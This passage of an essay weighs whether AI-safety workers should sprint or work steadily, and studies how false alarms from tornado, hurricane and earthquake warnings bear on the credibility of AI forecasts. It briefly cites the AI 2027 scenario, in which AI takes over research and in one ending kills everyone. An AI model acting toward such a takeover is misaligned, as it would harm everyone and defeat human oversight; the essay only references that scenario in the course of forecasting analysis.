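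Salamon answered that she would agree if only a single engineering project mattered and the person would be relevant to it for only a year or two. She thought neither was true. New staff would be more valuable after two years, when they knew how the organisation worked. Someone barely good enough to be hired adds only the difference between themselves and the next candidate. And because the field was still confused, it needed people who would notice when a project had stopped making sense. She expected people working 35 hours a week to do this more than people working 60.

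Part of that reply is out of date. Salamon was right in 2022 to think powerful AI was more than two years away, but Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Her point about the single project still holds, since nobody has found one project that would settle the matter.

Rob Bensinger, then Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), liked the post but thought it pushed readers in one direction. Many people need the opposite advice, he wrote, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without falling apart. He also objected to treating AI as separate from ordinary life. Parents who save for a child's education want the child to live long enough to use it, so reducing the risk from AI serves the same goal. Salamon's account of postponing having a child moved him towards her view on that question.

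Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, where this debate took place, doubted that ordinary life builds much capacity. People spend a lot of their time on things that make them happy or raise their standing with friends, and they may lose little by giving some of that up. Another commenter asked how an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more good than an hour of thinking about AI risk. The challenge is fair, and Salamon's case rests mostly on what she has seen in herself and in people around her. Pace also attributed the burnout he had seen to bad management and broken promises of support. If he is right, an organisation could get more work from its people by treating them better, without asking anyone to choose between health and output.

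### The case for sprinting

People who favour a sprint argue that if AI companies automate their own research in 2027, they will choose how to train and monitor the resulting systems within the next year or so. Someone who protects their health and savings until 2035 would then be ready for work that no longer exists. On this view, rest and savings are worth having only if there will be a later time to use them, and the odds of that have fallen sharply.

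The success curve supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky has written that he worked hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, where the curve is steepest. He knowingly sacrificed some of his future, burned himself out to some degree and doesn't regret it. He eased off once he thought the odds were much worse. Christiano's estimate for a reckless race is also near 50%, so anyone who accepts that estimate and Yudkowsky's rule has a reason to sprint now.

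A sprint also needs an end. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 LessWrong post by Valentine, argues that alarm helps people in a burning house but exhausts people whose house is sinking into quicksand over decades. Valentine proposes that people worried about AI stop and reconsider in January 2028 if the situation feels much as it did when he wrote. Commenters replied that many forecasts peak in the 2030s, so a quiet 2028 would refute few of them. One commenter thought most people should instead ease off now and sprint as the end gets near. That commenter made an exception for anyone who thinks the end is less than two years away, which now includes several of the forecasters described earlier.

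Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has stopped saving for retirement, as Wilkins reported in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). He said so in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). Cutting back on retirement savings is better than cutting back on sleep, because the consequences come decades later. At the hazard rate that fits Ord's forecast, there is about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI still won't have arrived in 25 years, while at Christiano's rate there is almost no chance. Soares's decision therefore looks sensible on Christiano's odds and risky on Ord's. It can help with AI only if the money goes to something useful for that purpose.

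Others have responded to the same fears by leaving. Financial Express reports that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma quit Anthropic in February to write and study poetry. In September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry altogether, a departure Chivers also covered in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon criticized companies that sprint, writing that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. This is a stricter version of Salamon's map condition, and it seems right for a company whose mistakes would affect everyone, though a person who risks only their own health needs less confidence.

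### Eighty hours a week or forty-five

Suppose two people start in December 2026. One works 80 hours a week, burns out after 18 months and never returns. The other keeps to 45 hours a week. The first stops in June 2028 with 6,240 hours, a total the second reaches after 32 months, in August 2029. If every hour does equal good, the first person will have done more only if powerful AI arrives before August 2029.

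The break-even date depends heavily on what the extra hours achieve and on how long the burnout lasts.

| Assumption about the sprinter | Arrival date at which the totals are equal |
|---|---|
| Never returns, and every hour is equally useful | August 2029 |
| Never returns, and hours beyond 45 a week are half as useful | January 2029 |
| Returns after six months at 30 hours a week | December 2030 |
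| Returns after a year at 45 hours a week | None, because the sprinter stays ahead |

In the last row, June 2028, the sprinter is 2,730 hours ahead, equal to 14 months of the steady colleague's work. A sprinter who then burns out but recovers fully in less than 14 months will therefore have worked more hours whenever AI arrives. The case against sprinting depends on burnout being long or permanent, as Shlegeris assumed it might be, or on sprinting damaging judgment, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

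If the burnout is permanent, the break-even date overstates the value of sprinting for someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive. The sprinter is never more than 2,730 hours ahead, but the steady worker would be 14,820 hours ahead by December 2035. If the hazard rate for AI's arrival is constant, the sprinter has a higher expected total only when that rate is above 55% a year, which means a median arrival date within about 15 months. At the 40% rate that fits Christiano's odds, the steady worker does 25% more good in expectation.

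The gap narrows when the threefold leverage multiplier for AI arriving before 2029 is included. The sprinter is then about 5% ahead at Christiano's rate, while the steady worker still leads by about 8% at Kokotajlo's rate of roughly a third a year. So even on the most alarming forecasts, a sprint that ends in permanent burnout is only about as good a bet as steady work, and on Ord's or Erdil's forecasts it is a bad bet.

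Work done before powerful AI arrives can be useful even if the project never reaches its peak. A common mistake is to treat the median estimate of AI's arrival date as a deadline, which would make a sprint look better than it is. *Enough about AI timelines, we already know what we need to* describes people who make this mistake and drop projects that might not peak until 2029. They then spend months looking for faster projects, which usually turn out to be worse.

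The right number of hours also varies from person to person. In *Hiking: an analogy for sustainable work*, a team leader wants colleagues who do their best work at a sustainable 60 hours a week to work 60, and those who do it at 40 to work 40. The leader likens someone who overworks to a hiker who hides being out of breath and so has to stop sooner. The comparison above doesn't apply to someone who can keep up 60 hours for years.

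### Whether hard work makes judgment worse

Elias Schmied's *A simple argument for trying less hard* (June 2026) makes a case that would hold even if nobody ever burned out. People who work on the long-term future often can't be sure that their work does more good than harm. Activism can turn people against a cause, badly designed regulation can make things worse, and concern about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now race each other. People doing this work need good judgment to avoid doing more harm than good. Schmied argues that pushing hard towards a goal biases how they read the evidence and leaves them less time to question the goal, so they should push less hard, other things being equal.

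Whether better judgment makes up for shorter hours depends on how close the work is to being as likely to harm as to help. Suppose help and harm would be equally large, and someone who works 80 hours a week has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming. The expected benefit is proportional to 80 × (0.51 − 0.49), or 1.6. At 45 hours a week, a 52% chance of helping gives 1.8, so one percentage point of better judgment outweighs 35 hours of work. But if the 80-hour worker has a 90% chance of helping, the benefit is 64, and the 45-hour worker could reach only 45 even with perfect judgment.

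Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a long-time funder of AI safety work, who puts his own odds at worse than 51 to 49. If that holds for most of the field, Schmied's argument is strong. It probably holds better for lobbying and strategy than for fixing a known security flaw. Schmied doesn't measure how much hard work distorts judgment, and accepts that the reasons for trying harder may outweigh this argument. A commenter added that reflecting on your course is also a way of trying hard, and that the danger is racing in a direction chosen beforehand.

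### Plans that assume a convenient world

People who lose hope are tempted to risk more than their health. In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky argued that humanity will almost certainly fail to make AI safe and should at least fail with dignity. Although the essay appeared on April Fools' Day, Jeffrey Ladish, replying in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), points out that Yudkowsky had said nearly all of it on other days. Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling tiny odds counts as much as doubling moderate ones. This gives people a reason to keep working when success looks unlikely.

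Much of the essay warns against a tempting line of reasoning. Someone has a plan that works only if alignment turns out to be easy in a particular way. They admit this is unlikely but assume it anyway, because they think everyone dies otherwise. Then they meet another unwelcome fact and set it aside for the same reason. If four such assumptions are independent and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is less than 1%. The person is now planning in detail for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist and has stopped preparing for the real one.

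Yudkowsky thinks a person can safely make at most one such assumption in a lifetime, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count of them. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly well and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to use it. Desperate schemes divert money and people from that preparation. They also tend to do harm, because their inventors answer every objection by saying that all is lost anyway.

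Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to lying, stealing and other breaches of ordinary ethics. A person who would rob a bank for a good cause usually considers the money but not the consequences for trust, for the cause's reputation and for everyone else who works on it. He says he can think of no extreme unethical act that would save the world, so breaking the rules would add a wrong without preventing the catastrophe. Lying also destroys the trust that people would need to coordinate quickly if hope did appear.

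This part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on his pessimism. It is stronger if the odds are better than he thinks, because there is more of value left to damage. A critic could still imagine a case where a lie would prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky answers that people in despair are bad at recognising such cases, so they do better with a firm rule than with a fresh calculation each time.

### When a long shot is rational

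Ladish agrees with most of this but finds the talk of dying demoralising. He borrows his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind should work out which draw would win and play as if it were coming, however unlikely it is, because playing carefully to limit the damage will almost certainly lose.

A gamble is right when its probability of winning, *g*, is higher than the probability of winning with careful play, *b*. A player with one winning card among the 40 left in the deck has a 2.5% chance of drawing it next, so gambling on that draw is right if careful play would win less often. The card player has little to lose and knows the gamble's chance of success, but someone who feels hopeless about AI usually lacks good evidence about how much they have to lose or how likely a gamble is to succeed.

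A pessimist who puts the chance of success through careful work at 1% has more to lose than that figure suggests, because they should allow for being wrong. If they give their own view 80% of the weight and give the other 20% to people who put the chance at one half, the average is nearly 11%. A gamble that would wreck the careful work therefore needs a chance of success above 11%, rather than 1%, to be worth taking. On Christiano's odds, hardly any gamble would be worth taking.

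The chance that the gamble will work is even harder to estimate. Commenters under Ladish's post objected that people dealing with AI, unlike card players, can't count the ways they could still win, and may destroy chances they never noticed while pursuing the one they thought of. Someone who despairs because no known plan works also has reason to doubt a plan they have just invented. Yudkowsky says that a scheme in this field that seems 40% likely to work has no real chance. Another commenter pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few readers who take up dangerous plans could outweigh many who take up good ones.

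Ladish accepted the danger but thought too few people were looking for good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated from hearing that every plan would fail. He also said playing to one's outs would mostly mean searching for them, for example by testing unlikely research ideas or recruiting exceptional people.

Gambles of that kind pass the test easily because they leave *b* almost unchanged. A researcher at the institute who spends three months on an idea with a 2% chance of working loses only those three months if it fails. If the institute stakes its whole reputation on a stunt with the same chance and the stunt fails, it loses everything the reputation could have helped it achieve later, and the failure may hurt other groups too.

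## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

An ordinary warning puts less at risk than a stunt, which could destroy the institute's reputation if it failed. If the institute tells legislators that transformative AI may be close and it doesn't arrive, some of them will listen less closely next time. Whether the warning was worth giving depends on how much less closely they listen. Researchers have studied this effect for decades in tornado, hurricane and earthquake warnings, and their results are more reassuring than the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

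### Why a bold warning costs more when it fails

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute's director is a reliable forecaster. If the director is reliable, events she calls certain happen 90% of the time, and events to which she gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. If she is unreliable, the event happens 5% of the time whatever she says. She can tell the legislator that powerful AI "will arrive by the end of 2027" or that there is "a 20% chance" of it. Suppose also that powerful AI has not arrived when 2028 begins.

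Bayes' rule gives the legislator's new opinion:

New odds that she is reliable = old odds × (chance of nothing happening if she is reliable ÷ chance of nothing happening if she isn't)

After the bold warning, the ratio in brackets is 0.10/0.95, and the legislator's 50% falls to about 10%. After the 20% warning, the ratio is 0.80/0.95, and the 50% falls only to 46%. Thirteen failed 20% warnings would lower the legislator's 50% as much as one failed bold warning.

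The bold speaker also has more to gain. If AI arrives in time, the legislator's confidence in her rises to 95%, compared with 80% if she had given the 20% figure. By the legislator's estimate, her expected gain and expected loss are equal. That doesn't help the director much, because trust gained when transformative AI arrives may come too late to use.

Explaining a warning protects the speaker's credibility in the same way as giving a probability. If the director tells the legislator beforehand what could delay AI, the legislator may think even a reliable forecaster had a 40% chance of being wrong. His confidence in her then falls to 30% after a false alarm, instead of 10%. But this protection lasts only as long as he remembers what she said. If half the legislators remember "20%" as "will", average confidence across all of them falls to 28%.

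### When a warning is worth giving

Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives within the period the warning covers. The warning does *B*₁ of good if AI arrives in that period. If AI doesn't, the speaker loses a share *c* of their later influence, which would have been worth *B*₂. Warning is the better choice if

*pB*₁ > (1 − *p*)*cB*₂

If *p* is 0.2 and the two benefits are equal, the warning is worth giving as long as it reduces later influence by less than 25%. The table lists this break-even value of *c* for other cases.

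| Chance that AI arrives in the period | Benefits equal | Later influence worth twice as much | Warning worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 16% |
| 20% | 25% | 13% | 75% |
| 33% | 50% | 25% | Any loss is acceptable |
| 50% | Any loss is acceptable | 50% | Any loss is acceptable |

If the director's influence is proportional to the legislator's confidence in her, she loses 81% of it if the bold warning fails and 9% if the 20% warning fails. At a *p* of 0.2 and with equal benefits, she should give the 20% warning rather than the bold one. A bold warning might win more attention, but it would be worth giving only if it did more than three times as much good as her later influence.

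The rule assumes that a warning achieves nothing if AI comes late. If the warning led to a law that did even a tenth as much good in that case, the break-even value would rise from 25% to 35%.

### Whether people act on the next warning

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the cry-wolf effect a research subject with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In laboratory experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and found that they were less afraid when he threatened them again. But people who are less afraid may still evacuate when told to.

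Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) later measured what people did, in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The share of alarms the students responded to roughly matched the share that were real. Something similar has happened in the town of Carnation, Washington, where a dam alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds nobody else coming.

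By contrast, false alarms seem to have deterred few people from evacuating for hurricanes in South Carolina. In 1996 the governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Within two weeks of Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had interviewers question 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at grocery and discount stores. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The rise was probably because Fran was the stronger storm. About three-quarters of people made the same choice both times. When asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they would stay, but only a few of them blamed the earlier alarms, and most of that group had stayed home for both storms.

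Officials did less well, with 6% to 8% of people naming the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Dow thought officials had lost a good deal of credibility, but without a survey from before Bertha she couldn't show that the false alarms were the cause. People seemed to be making decisions by checking the storm's track and strength themselves. For the institute, this would mean that legislators might still take AI seriously after a failed warning but get their information from someone else.

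Tornado warnings allow a test with many more false alarms, since about three in four American tornado warnings are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning time. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. These effects are large, and casualties are hard to misreport. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons their controls missed.

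In a survey study, *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. They also matched the answers to official records and found that people's actual experience of errors partly explained who thought the warnings were inaccurate.

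*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found the opposite in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action or correlate with the share they thought were false. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act. Lim and colleagues also review an earlier survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues, which likewise found that people misjudged their county's false alarm rate, but in which those in counties with more false alarms took less action.

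Lim and colleagues' null result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. On average, 87–88% of warnings in their participants' counties were false, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning was false. Someone used to 80% false alarms may behave much like someone used to 100%, and the surveys included few people with reliable warnings for comparison. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures therefore still count as evidence that frequent false alarms do some harm.

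There is much less evidence that a single false alarm does harm. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for emergency planners, concludes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the first one failed. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) draws the same conclusion from the research. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a listener who knows how a sound forecast can fail learns little from one failure. However, Mackie adds that warnings about hazards with a high rate of false alarms do become less effective over time at prompting people to act.

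### Whether stating a probability protects trust

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested two remedies, giving fewer false alarms and stating the probability. Jared LeClerc describes the experiment in full in his dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). He asked 388 students to decide, for each of 60 winter nights, whether to salt a town's roads, and analysed the decisions of 354 of them. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting them on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most of the students also got advice from a computer program.

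Because the penalty was five times the cost of salting, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A program that followed this ideal rule recommended salting on 45 nights, but it didn't freeze on 29 of them, so even the best possible advice was a false alarm 64% of the time. The same is true of any severe but unlikely danger, so someone who warns about AI exactly when they should may be wrong much more often than right.

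LeClerc gave other groups programs that recommended salting at a 10%, 30% or 40% chance of frost, which produced false alarm rates of 68%, 60% and 53%. Some students at each threshold also saw the probability of frost.

| Recommendation at a 20% chance of frost | Advice only | Advice and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected cost per night (best possible $920) | $1,050 | $991 |
| Trust, from 1 to 6 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
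| How often students followed the advice, relative to students who made the same choices without it | 1.11 | 1.20 |

Showing people the probability cut the avoidable cost by almost half. The difference in trust at this threshold might be due to chance, but across all four thresholds trust rose from 2.49 to 2.74, which is statistically significant. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which gave fewer false alarms, had no significant effect on cost, trust or compliance. So showing the probability helped more than raising the threshold, although trust remained low in every group.

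More recent experiments had similar results. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared five ways of showing a tornado's likelihood with the current American warning, which marks an area on a map and gives no probability. People who saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, though colour-coded maps caused several misunderstandings.

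A stated probability can also weaken the response to a warning. In LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, students who saw that figure salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Salting was the right choice in that range, but the students apparently didn't think a one-in-five chance was reason enough to pay for it. A legislator who hears of a 20% chance of powerful AI by 2028 may react the same way. In that case, stating the probability lowers *B*₁ as well as *c*. If it halved the warning's benefit, the break-even value at a *p* of 0.2 would fall from 25% to 12.5%, which is still above the 9% loss from the failed 20% warning in the legislator example.

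LeClerc suggests that forecasters could also state how far a risk is above its normal level. By one estimate, a smoker's risk of lung cancer is only 1.25%, but that is almost six times a non-smoker's. He warns that this can make people too cautious. Such comparisons are also hard to make for transformative AI, which has no normal rate.

In another of his experiments, students who were first given a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Many officials are only now hearing about AI risk, so a conspicuous early mistake could do more lasting damage to their trust than the same mistake by a forecaster they have known for years.

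### Waiting for an earthquake

Frost and tornado warnings prove right or wrong within hours. *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California* (Turner, Nigg and colleagues, 1980) examines a warning that remained unresolved for years, which makes it the closest parallel to AI. In February 1976 scientists announced that ground in southern California had risen, possibly a sign of a coming great earthquake. In April the scientist James Whitcomb tentatively predicted an earthquake within a year. In the autumn Henry Minturn, who falsely presented himself as a geophysicist, predicted one for 20 December. Whitcomb withdrew his prediction that December, and Minturn's date passed without an earthquake. The uplift remained, and nobody could say when the danger from it would end.

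In February 1977 the team interviewed 1,450 people, 43% of whom expected a damaging earthquake within the next twelve months. No such earthquake occurred. The team surveyed new groups until the end of 1978 and went back to some of the original participants.

The share expecting an earthquake soon did fall, but mostly in the first few months, well before the year was up. More people said they didn't know, and people became less willing to have scientists publish uncertain predictions. But they didn't prepare any less or become more suspicious that scientists were hiding information. Among 348 people the team interviewed in both February 1977 and late 1978, the share who thought scientists could already predict earthquakes accurately rose from 45% to 58%.

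Turner and colleagues then looked for groups that might have lost faith even if the wider public had not, such as people who distrusted officials or had a low opinion of science. They found no consistent pattern. They also point out that the boy in the fable knew there was no wolf. The villagers learned that he was a liar, which damages trust much more than learning that an honest forecaster was wrong.

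The study may have missed some of the damage, because its first interviews took place a year after the first warning. The scientists who reported the uplift had also never set a one-year limit, so when the year passed, only the public's guess had failed. That is a good reason to leave a date out of a warning if the evidence doesn't support one.

Listeners may read a specific date into a forecast that gives only a period. Many people understood Whitcomb to have said that the earthquake would come in April 1977, when his one-year period ended. Many also treated the warnings as preliminary and expected scientists to announce when it was time to act, though the scientists had not promised to. Politicians who hear that AI may transform the world within five years could easily make the same mistakes, preparing for the fifth year or waiting for a final warning that never comes.

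In a later case, a precise date did less harm than one might expect. Iben Browning predicted a major earthquake around 3 December 1990 on the New Madrid fault in the central United States. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but heavy news coverage caused serious public alarm. *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, by Major and Atwood, found that after the day passed quietly, some people rated the news reports less credible than before and others rated them more credible. Eight years later, the Southeast Missourian (1998) reported on a study by the sociologist John Farley that found residents were not much concerned about a major earthquake, though eight quiet years might have produced the same result without Browning's prediction.

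### The cost of not warning

Experts also lose trust when something happens that they didn't warn about. On New Year's Day 1979, a moderate earthquake that no one had predicted shook the Los Angeles area, and Turner's team quickly ran another survey. Belief that scientists would eventually learn to predict earthquakes fell back to its level of early 1977, and the share of people who thought it very important for the government to spend money on enforcing building codes dropped from 64% to 45%. Both measures had held up during the previous two years, when the expected disaster didn't come. Belief in scientists' present ability didn't fall after the earthquake.

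Ripberger and colleagues found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the Weather Service. The Los Angeles Times (1992) wrote that California's seismologists lost public confidence both when a forecast earthquake failed to strike and when one took them by surprise. Advisers who think only about false alarms may therefore stay silent too often. Mackie's thesis, *Warning Fatigue* (2013), describes how emergency agencies that fear tiring the public can be tempted to delay a warning or understate how bad a disaster might be.

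The decision rule can include this loss. Suppose the legislator thinks a reliable expert would warn before four out of five such events, and an unreliable one would warn before one out of five. If the director says nothing and the event happens, his confidence in her falls from 50% to 20%, so she loses 60% of her influence. If that influence would still have been useful afterwards, then at a *p* of 0.2 and with equal benefits, the break-even value for warning rises from 25% to 40%.

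The correction applies only if people survive the first disaster, because nobody will be left after an AI takeover to blame the experts who kept quiet. If AI automates research in 2027 and causes a serious but limited accident, governments will look for advisers who saw it coming.

### How far this carries over to AI

Several differences suggest that a failed warning about AI would do more harm than a failed tornado warning. A quarter of American tornado warnings are right, which regularly reminds people why the warnings exist. Transformative AI can arrive only once, and until it does, every predicted date that passes will be a false alarm. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* describes a model of flood warnings in which public trust rises and falls with the system's recent successes and failures. In that model, false alarms matter most in well-protected places that rarely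 flood. People who warn about AI can partly make up for the lack of successes by correctly forecasting nearer events, such as how fast AI will speed up research.

Listeners can also replace an AI expert more easily than they can replace a weather service. A family in Alabama has to rely on the National Weather Service's radar even after a dozen false alarms, but a legislator who has lost patience with the institute can call a different think tank or one of the AI companies. Studies of whether people take shelter therefore probably understate how much an individual organisation could lose by raising false alarms.

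Bushfires in Australia are closer to AI in their timing, with repeated warnings but a major disaster only once every ten or twenty years. Mackie argues in her thesis that people are more likely to tire of warnings about slow threats like these than about sudden ones. She followed residents through the 2011–12 fire season and found signs that media talk about fires over the winter had tired them before the official warnings began. The institute's credibility with the public may likewise depend on many headlines written by others.

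Political disputes can do more damage than false alarms. In April 2026 forecasters issued a red warning for New Zealand's North Island as a cyclone approached, and some councils declared emergencies. One mayor refused to join them and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues call the result fatigue with institutions rather than with warnings. AI companies, their critics and rival parties all have reasons to question each other's motives, so a failed forecast about AI will probably lead to arguments about who benefited from it.

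A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. In June 2026 hundreds of people in Wellington evacuated before a storm swell with waves of up to about ten metres, and critics later asked whether officials had overreacted because there was so little damage. Similarly, if a law prevents an AI disaster, the public will see no disaster and may doubt that the law was needed. Eaves and colleagues recommend explaining the reasons for a warning when it is given and publishing an open review afterwards, as California requires of its emergency agencies. The institute could do the same by recording its probability estimate, its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind, then reporting on all three when the period ends.

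No study gives a value of *c* for AI. The disaster research makes it plausible that an institute would lose under 10% of its later influence after one false alarm, if the warning was well explained and gave a modest probability. The loss would be much larger if the institute had said AI was certain to arrive by a given date, or had issued a long series of failed warnings. Whether a 10% loss is acceptable depends on the forecast. Suppose the institute warns legislators that powerful AI may arrive in the next 18 months, and the two benefits are equal. At the hazard rate that fits Ord's forecast, the chance of arrival in that time is about 6.5%, so the warning is worth giving only if a false alarm would reduce the institute's later influence by less than 7%. At the rate that fits Christiano's odds, the chance is 45% and the institute could accept a loss of up to 82%. If the staff agree with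 Ord, they would do better to warn of a 20% chance within five years, which raises the acceptable loss to 25%.

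## What have warnings about AI done to the standing of those who gave them?

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, and political leaders promised to examine it. Soon afterwards Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies global risks, suggested to his colleagues that they might have succeeded too well and too soon. He thought powerful AI was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, people in 2028 would have seen the benefits of AI and some of its smaller harms but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Yet the danger might just be starting to become acute, and politicians who felt they had embarrassed themselves once would be harder to convince.

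A commenter replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would sense that more was coming, so few would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible to likely. Another commenter doubted that policy debates work this way. In this commenter's view, either people who enjoyed the benefits of AI and had seen no disaster would say that the alarmists had slowed down something wonderful, or anger over lost jobs and misinformation would lead to limits on how industry uses AI without making AI research safer.

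### Concern has lasted, but trust is harder to measure

The first commenter's prediction has held up well so far. In the Pew surveys that The Living Library reproduces, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was still 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, the share has kept rising and has reached 55%, the first majority in that age group, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

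Fear of extinction is also common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll for Politico from the same month, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. In that poll, 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue.

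According to The Blaze, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to write in favour of slowing development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, but President Trump rejected the idea.

None of this fully tests Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear, because 2028 has not arrived and AI has advanced much faster than in the future he imagined. The closest test is the period from 2023 to 2025, when many people heard warnings about extinction and saw no catastrophe, and concern in the Pew surveys fell by only two percentage points.

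These polls also measure worry about AI, and people can share a worry without trusting those who first raised it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom signed the 2023 statement. But people may distrust these leaders for many reasons besides their warnings, and the figure doesn't measure trust in independent researchers.

The second commenter was partly right about what would worry people. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. Most respondents wanted development to slow, but very few wanted it to stop, and most thought the United States had to move faster than China. A legislator can therefore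 share the public's concern and still reject what the researchers recommend.

Liberals have also become more receptive to the warnings, while conservatives overall have not. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

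Individual experts have kept their audience even though their estimates differ enormously. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10–20% but calls all such numbers wild guesses. In 2023 he said powerful AI might be 5 to 20 years away. The earliest of those dates is 2028, so he hasn't yet had to explain a missed forecast.

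### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated warning from the AI Futures Project, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of two endings, later kills everyone. When it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the team also calls AGI. But his median was 2028, so he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after the year in the title. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031.

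The team had chosen the title "AI 2027" by survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", but he now thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that the title had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Others thought any title without a year would have drawn less attention. Another commenter thought the year didn't matter much, because if AI has made great progress by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

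Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website, and the team had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview that May. This attention also brought closer scrutiny. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* came from a critic who had been happy to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, until its continued spread, including a video with millions of views, made that seem unwise.

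A simple calculation suggests how much the year in the title might hurt the authors' standing. Suppose a reader judges the authors as the legislator in the earlier example judged the institute's director, and takes the title to mean that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. If the year passes without AGI, the reader's confidence in the authors falls from 50% to about 10%. If the reader had taken the forecast to mean, say, a 40% chance of AGI by then, confidence would fall to 39%. If AGI does arrive in time, confidence rises to 95% under the first reading and 89% under the second. The bolder reading therefore leaves confidence 6 points higher if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and 29 points lower if it doesn't, so the title has to win over many extra readers to be worth that risk.

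### What the first delay cost

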